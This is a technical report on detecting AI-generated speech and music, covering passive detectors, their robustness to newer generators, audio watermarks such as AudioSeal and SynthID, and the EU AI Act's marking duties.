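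With BigVGAN, most of the evidence this detector used came from the generated spectrogram, not from the vocoder. That evidence may include unnatural timing and intonation as well as faults in the spectrogram's texture. A good enough vocoder therefore seems to leave few traces for learned detectors to respond to, which qualifies the argument of *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* (2026) that most of these detectors have been responding to traces of the vocoder. The argument may still hold for older vocoders and for Vocos.

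It also weakens the bitrate argument. If decoders keep improving, detectors will have to rely more on evidence in the spectrogram, which has far fewer values than the waveform.

### What retraining recovers

Shin and colleagues then trained F5-TTS further against a new second network, without using any of the test detectors. The speech scored about as well as before on automatic quality measures, and all three detectors they tested did worse. On LibriSpeech, the error rate of a small version of AASIST rose from 28.8% to 47.7%, which is nearly as bad as guessing. About two-thirds of that increase came from a change in loudness alone, so the result reflects the detector's sensitivity to loudness as much as the changes to the generator.

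They next gave the XLS-R detector about 2,600 examples of the updated generator's speech, with matching genuine recordings, and trained it further. They did this once with LibriSpeech recordings and once with VCTK, a collection of read sentences. These are the equal error rates on LibriSpeech speakers who were not in the training data:

| Speech to detect | Original detector | Retrained on LibriSpeech | Retrained on VCTK |
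|---|---|---|---|
| Updated F5-TTS | 19.4% | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| F5-TTS before the update | 15.5% | 1.4% | 5.9% |
| Genuine speech passed through BigVGAN | 38.0% | 40.8% | 35.5% |

After the update, the audio still contained evidence that the old detector missed. Retraining even improved detection of the earlier F5-TTS, which was not in the new examples.

The last row is less encouraging for the defender. Every synthetic example in the retraining had passed through BigVGAN and none of the genuine ones had, so the detector could have learned BigVGAN's trace. It mostly didn't, perhaps because the faults in the generated spectrogram were easier to learn. Shin and colleagues did not train a detector on BigVGAN copies alone, which would have tested whether the decoder leaves a detectable trace.

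Retraining also raised the detector's error rate on the celebrity recordings of In-the-Wild, from 7.5% to 10.7% after the LibriSpeech training and to 9.5% after the VCTK training. A defender who keeps adding new generators has to keep audio from the old ones in the training data.

### Successive versions of Suno and Udio

Music provides the longest record of how detectors perform as commercial generators change. Han and colleagues report that SpecTTTra, a detector trained on early Suno and Udio songs, had an F1 score of 97.0% on songs of that generation, 86.9% on a later collection and 64.6% on songs from the newest generators. CLAM, the detector that compares voice and accompaniment, scored 99.3%, 92.5% and 78.7% on the same three sets.

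A detector trained on the new version can do much better. In tests by Dugelay and colleagues, SpecTTTra as released had an AUROC of 0.997 on Suno v3.5 and 0.714 on Suno v5. The peak detector, after training on each version, was nearly perfect on both. Suno had changed enough to make the older detector much less reliable, but its songs still had a pattern that a logistic regression could learn from a few thousand examples. As in the earlier tests, the genuine songs came from a separate collection, which may explain some of the peak detector's accuracy.

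Bordovský's *Generalising AI-Music Detection* (2026) seems to contradict this. Bordovský tried to detect decoder traces with hand-made measurements that needed no training. One measured how regularly spaced the peaks in the spectrum were. Its AUROC was 0.37, worse than guessing, because the harmonics of real instruments are regularly spaced too. Another measured energy that stays at the same frequency as the music changes. Its AUROC was 0.68, and it worked well on songs by the open generators AudioLDM and MusicGen but missed those by Suno and Udio. Bordovský concludes that the polished output of the commercial systems suppresses the trace.

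The peak detector's results suggest that the trace is weaker but still present. The detector has an advantage because it learns which frequencies to check for each generator. Bordovský's measurement was made without that information, as was the energy test in the worked example.

*ArtifactNet* (Oh, 2026) looks for a trace that many generators share. It uses a network that imitates software for separating songs into instruments, and examines the residue that such software leaves behind. On held-out tracks from a benchmark with 22 generators, it caught 97.6% of the AI-generated songs and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the genuine ones, though many of those generators had also produced songs in its training data. Oh suggests that the trace comes from what neural codecs lose when they match each frame to a codebook, and concedes that future generators without neural codecs may not leave it.

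### Fooling every detector that anyone could build

In the tests by Shin, Dugelay and Han and their colleagues, detection recovered once a detector had trained on the new generator's output. Han's detector needed only five songs from each generator. The result closest to an exception comes from Xiao and colleagues, whose speech detector got worse when they trained it to treat DAC's copies of genuine speech as fake. But the peak detector caught nearly all of DAC's copies of songs, so the speech detector's failure probably doesn't mean that DAC leaves no trace.

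A generator would have to match genuine audio very closely to stay undetected after detectors are retrained. In the worked example, where the detector has access to the pattern of the fault, the generator's error would have to be about 0.000035 standard deviations per sample to hold the AUROC to 0.55 on a five-minute song in CD-quality stereo. If the standard deviation is 1,000 steps on the 16-bit scale, the average error is about a thirtieth of one step. The generator would have to be this accurate for every pattern a defender might learn from samples, including patterns nobody has thought of yet.

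No theorem rules out a generator that leaves no detectable trace. A generator that drew its output from exactly the same probability distribution as real recordings would be undetectable by definition. But no theorem shows that developers will build one. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that even the best detector does little better than chance if the total variation distance between the real and generated distributions is small. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that detection remains possible if the distance stays above zero and the detector gets enough samples. Neither result predicts how small the distance will become for real generators, and nobody can measure it directly for signals as long as audio recordings.

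Even a very large total variation distance doesn't guarantee that a usable detector exists. For example, ordinary encryption software can expand a secret 256-bit key into a million random-looking bits. It can produce at most 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 possible outputs, so its distance from true coin tosses is practically 1. Yet nobody has a practical test that tells them apart, and anyone who found one would have broken the cipher. A decoder's limited set of outputs likewise proves that a difference exists, but a detector also needs a quick way to find it. Today's decoders leave peaks and other regularities that are easy to find, since nobody designed them to be hard to find.

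A forger also doesn't have to imitate all genuine audio. Suppose a generator perfectly imitates one kind of poor mobile connection, which accounts for 1% of a bank's genuine calls. A detector that flagged every call of that kind would catch all the fakes and flag only 1% of the genuine calls, giving it an AUROC of about 0.995. But if only one call in 10,000 were fake, nearly all of its alarms would be false, and nothing in the sound could distinguish the false alarms from the fakes.

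## Does audio's spare capacity make watermarks work better?

A passive detector depends on mistakes that generators make, and developers can fix those. A provider adds a watermark on purpose, so it can remain even if the generator's output is otherwise perfect. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) traces the word to papermakers in thirteenth-century Italy, whose wire moulds left a design that showed against the light. Digital watermarks appeared in the early 1990s. Broadcasters have used them to monitor what television stations air, and film studios have used them to trace leaked copies.

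### Where a mark can hide

A recording has room for a watermark because listeners don't perceive most of its information. Thirty seconds of speech contain roughly 3 million bits of entropy beyond what a good codec would keep, and many of those bits can change without changing how the speech sounds. A loud sound also hides a quieter one at about the same time and pitch, an effect called *masking*. According to *LambdaMark* (2026), modern audio watermarks use masking by placing the pattern where the original already has a lot of energy.

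Text has little spare capacity. The transcript of those thirty seconds holds about 450 bits, and readers see every character. A text generator can still add a mark by favouring some words over others when several would do. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text, and that experts reject claims that such marks make the writing worse. But many words have no good substitute, so a short passage offers few choices.

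### How a faint pattern becomes detectable

Suppose a provider uses a secret key to produce a random sequence of +1s and −1s, one for each sample, and adds it to some speech at 1% of the speech's average level. A detector with the same key multiplies each sample x_t by its sign b_t, adds up the results and divides by the overall size of the signal:

score = Σ b_t x_t / √(Σ x_t²)

In unmarked audio the signs are unrelated to the sound, so the score averages zero with a standard deviation of 1. In marked audio it averages about 0.01 × √n for n samples. At 16,000 samples per second, the detector would catch these shares of marked clips:

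| Length | Average score | Caught with 1% false positives | Caught with one false positive in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.3 | 14% | 0.02% |
| 10 seconds | 4.0 | 95% | 23% |
| 30 seconds | 6.9 | over 99.99% | 98.5% |

This is the correlator from the earlier example, except that the provider chose the pattern instead of having to discover it. Random signs also solve the problem that makes passive detectors flag genuine recordings, because nothing about a microphone or a room can make a recording match the provider's secret random sequence. The provider can therefore calculate the false positive rate in advance, for any microphone or accent.

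For the bank that scans every call, where one call in 10,000 is fake, about 99% of alarms would then be correct, compared with about 1% for the passive detector. This assumes thirty-second clips and the strictest threshold in the table. It also assumes, much less realistically, that every fake carries a watermark.

The same arithmetic applies to text, which has far fewer samples. Suppose a key labels half of the possible tokens at each step as favoured, and the generator picks a favoured token 60% of the time instead of 50%. The score then averages 0.2 × √n over n tokens. Thirty seconds of speech contains roughly 100 tokens, so the average score is 2.0, enough to detect only 37% of marked transcripts at a 1% false positive rate. Matching the audio clip's score of 6.9 would take about 1,200 tokens, or six minutes of speech.

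A constant hiss at 1% would be audible in the pauses between words, so real systems vary the mark's loudness with that of the speech. Most now use a neural network trained to do this.

### AudioSeal

The best-documented example is AudioSeal, from Meta and the French research institute Inria. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes its two networks. The *embedder* takes a finished waveform and produces the mark, a second waveform of the same length, which the software adds to the original. The *detector* gives each of the 16,000 samples per second a probability of being marked, and the average over the clip determines whether it counts as synthetic.

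The two networks train together on one-second clips from 4,500 hours of speech. In each clip, the software picks five windows of a tenth of a second. It restores the unmarked original in 40% of them, replaces 20% with silence and 20% with another recording, and leaves the rest unchanged. This teaches the detector to find where a mark starts and stops. The software then applies one simulated edit, such as a filter, echo, noise or a change of speed, and the edits the detector handles worst come up most often.

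Other parts of the training keep the mark inaudible by comparing its loudness with that of the speech in each frequency band and short window, and penalising it most where it stands out most. AudioSeal's mark has about 17 times as much power as that of an earlier system, WavMark, yet listeners rated AudioSeal's speech closer to the original. They gave it 77 out of 100, WavMark's 72 and the unmarked speech 80.

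San Roman and colleagues tested detection on 10,000 watermarked and 10,000 unwatermarked ten-second clips. Averaged over 15 conditions, most of them edits to the audio, the AUROC was 0.97 for AudioSeal and 0.84 for WavMark. AudioSeal's detection was perfect after MP3 and AAC compression but only 61% accurate after a filter removed low frequencies.

A watermark detector also avoids mistaking a decoder's traces for synthetic speech. A passive classifier trained on Meta's speech generator Voicebox perfectly distinguished generated clips from original recordings. When the genuine clips had been passed through a vocoder, its accuracy fell to between 70% and 91%, depending on how much of each fake was synthetic. AudioSeal classified every clip correctly because the genuine vocoded clips carried no watermark. It also located one second of watermarked speech inside a ten-second clip almost exactly,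 whereas a leading passive detector missed most edits to a single word.

### What neural codecs do to a mark

Compression is the main threat to a hidden mark, because a codec saves bits by discarding what listeners don't hear. O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow*, tested five watermarks on five-second clips of clean speech. One of the five, MaskMark, was their own earlier design. These are the shares of marked clips that each detector caught with 1% false positives:

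| Compression | AudioSeal | Timbre | MaskMark | WavMark | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Opus | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Neural codec, 24,000 bits/s | 100% | 68% | 15% | 0% | 26% |
| Neural codec, 4,800 bits/s | 0% | 1% | 3% | 0% | 44% |
| Neural codec, 2,200 bits/s | 1% | 6% | 7% | 0% | 2% |

The marks survive traditional codecs far better than neural ones at low bitrates. A neural codec discards fine detail, including the mark, and generates a plausible replacement. O'Reilly and colleagues conclude that such codecs bring detection close to zero for every watermark, which slightly overstates their results. The Collaborative mark, which a vocoder adds as it produces the waveform, was still detectable in 37% to 44% of clips after three of the codecs. After neural denoisers, which clean up noisy speech, each mark was detectable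 in at most 4% of clips.

These results limit how much spare capacity can help. An inaudible mark has to fit in the bits that listeners don't need, and a better codec removes more of those bits. A messaging service that adopted a very efficient codec to save bandwidth could erase marks unintentionally.

Independent tests also found AudioSeal less reliable after speed changes than its developers reported. San Roman and colleagues reported 99% accuracy on speech played 25% faster. O'Reilly and colleagues detected only 15% of marked clips after much smaller speed changes, and other researchers later detected at most 17%.

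Several groups have tried to make marks survive neural codecs. In *CRAW*, Chernin and Fetaya (2026) included neural compression among the simulated edits during training. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) reports that the choice of training codec matters a great deal. Training against either Mimi or SNAC, two efficient codecs, protected the mark against many others, but training against one of the pair didn't protect it against the other.

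Another approach puts the watermark in the codec's internal representation of the sound instead of the waveform. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), a mark of this kind was still detectable in 89.3% of clips after four passes through Encodec at 24,000 bits per second, compared with 11.2% for AudioSeal. However, the message in the mark could be recovered from only 24.6% of clips. *NeuMark* (2026) reports a similar advantage under neural codecs, though waveform marks remained highly competitive after ordinary edits. Speed changes caused problems for every method.

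### Marks in the generator's choices

A generator can also put a watermark in something listeners can hear, such as which word of "I like apples" it stresses. Generators that produce tokens make thousands of such choices, large and small, and a secret key can bias them. KGW, an older scheme originally designed for text, makes a fixed quarter of the possible tokens more likely. Its detector turns the audio back into tokens and counts how many belong to that quarter.

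For text, the detector reads the same tokens that the generator chose. Audio tokens are first decoded into a waveform, and some of them change when the detector re-encodes it. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (Lee, Jeong and Liu, 2026) measured this with Mimi, the codec of the spoken-dialogue model Moshi. Mimi describes each frame with eight layers of tokens. When recorded speech was encoded, decoded and re-encoded, 72% of the tokens in the first layer stayed the same, but only 17% in the eighth.

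Their watermark, Redwing, relies on the fact that when a token changes, it usually becomes one of a few others that sound like it. They counted these substitutions over 20 hours of speech and built a graph that links tokens that often replace each other. Each token then gets a number from the graph's eigenvectors, and linked tokens get similar numbers. (The method is called "spectral" because of these eigenvectors, not because it uses sound frequencies.) In each frame, a secret sign determines whether the generator favours tokens with high numbers or low ones. The detector multiplies each token's number by the sign for its frame and adds up the results, as in the worked example.

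Lee and colleagues tested 600 spoken answers from Moshi, with thresholds that allowed 1% false positives. These are the shares of marked answers that the two detectors caught, before and after eight passes through Mimi:

| Length of answer | Redwing, before | Redwing, after | KGW, before | KGW, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 s | 75.6% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 1.8% |
| 4 to 8 s | 98.8% | 75.8% | 93.6% | 8.5% |
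| 8 to 12 s | 100% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 9.6% |
| 12 to 16 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 13.5% |

Redwing's score should grow with the square root of the answer's length. Starting from 39.5% in the shortest group and assuming bell-curve scores, this rule predicts about 71%, 94% and 99% for the other three, close to the actual results. Most passive detectors gained less from extra length than the rule predicts, so extra length seems to help watermark detectors more than passive ones.

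Waveform marks had nearly the opposite strengths in the same study. AudioSeal, Timbre and CRAW were still detectable in 100% of Moshi's answers after eight rounds of MP3 compression, but one pass through Mimi removed most waveform marks and four passes removed CRAW. Cropping an answer hardly affected Timbre or CRAW, but Redwing was then detectable in only 2% of cases because the detector could no longer match signs to frames. Lee and colleagues suggest that a provider could use both kinds of mark, but they haven't tested how the two interact.

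Making a watermark robust can also lower audio quality. Redwing lowered a predicted naturalness score for Moshi from 3.15 to 3.05, about as much as KGW did, and CRAW lowered it to 2.92.

### False alarms and forged marks

The guarantee against false positives in the worked example comes from the secret random signs. A trained detector such as AudioSeal's has no such guarantee. Lee and colleagues ran it on 1,000 recordings of real people, using the threshold they had set on unmarked speech from Moshi, and it flagged 4.3% of them. After eight passes through Encodec, it flagged 79.1%, while Redwing's detector flagged 0.5%. AudioSeal's networks are based on Encodec's design, so the codec may leave a pattern that resembles the mark, though nobody has tested this. Some high detection rates for AudioSeal after neural compression don't show that the watermark survived, because the detector also flags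 unmarked audio.

Someone could also add a mark to a genuine recording on purpose. San Roman and colleagues warn that attackers might do this to overwhelm a detection system. A single forged mark could do more harm, for instance by letting a politician dismiss a real recording as AI-generated. Anyone with access to an embedder that accepts any waveform can add such a mark.

Access to the detector also helps attackers. When San Roman and colleagues simulated an attacker who had AudioSeal's detector, detection errors rose by around 80% with little loss of sound quality. Attackers without it did much less damage. The researchers recommend publishing the training code but keeping the detector's weights private, so the public has to rely on the provider's own checking service.

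### Signed records

A signed provenance record is much harder to forge without the provider's secret key. It typically includes a *hash*, a short number calculated from the file's contents that changes if any of them change. The record is therefore strong evidence of where an untouched file came from, but it can't show where a re-recorded one came from.

A watermark can carry a reference number that lets software restore an audio file's record if it goes missing. The software reads the number from the sound, looks up the record in a database and reattaches it. The watermark needs enough bits to hold the number. AudioSeal's 16-bit message has 65,536 possible values, enough to identify a version of a generator, but giving each of 100 billion items its own number would take 37 bits.

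### Who marks their audio

Google's watermark, SynthID, is the most widely used. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that it had marked over 100 billion items by May 2026, including images, video and music from Google's generator Lyria. OpenAI, ElevenLabs and the Korean company Kakao have also adopted it. OpenAI's adoption doesn't establish that it marks audio, since SynthID also works on images.

Google has said less about how SynthID works on audio than Meta has about AudioSeal. Fletcher, in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, writes that each file gets its own pattern, that the pattern survives compression, trimming and speed changes, and that nobody can copy it onto audio that ElevenLabs didn't generate. The last claim, if true, would prevent the simplest forgeries. But Fletcher gives no error rates, and the experience with AudioSeal is a reason to test these claims independently,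 especially the one about speed changes.

ElevenLabs first marked text-to-speech from free accounts and planned to mark all its audio within weeks. It also issues C2PA records and hopes to use SynthID to reattach them. According to its help page *Audio detector*, the company's checking tool finds only ElevenLabs marks, no other platform can read them, and speech made on its service with other companies' models is generally unmarked. If the tool finds no mark, it uses a passive classifier, which catches 80% of unmodified ElevenLabs audio. A clip that the tool doesn't flag could still have come from any other generator.

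### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July and is in force, gave some providers longer. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that generators already on the market by 2 August had until 2 December to comply. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that this extension covered synthetic audio but none of the Act's other transparency duties.

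The extension has now ended. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. The European Commission (2026) says signatories will be able to use the code to demonstrate compliance once the Commission and the AI Board approve it.

The law can reach a company that sells access to a generator much more easily than a person who runs one at home. *P2Mark* (2025) notes that when developers release a speech generator openly, users can skip a separate watermarking step or alter one built into the code. It proposes putting the watermark in the generator's weights, which would make it harder to remove. But people have already downloaded unmarked generators, and a criminal who wants to clone a voice can use one of those.
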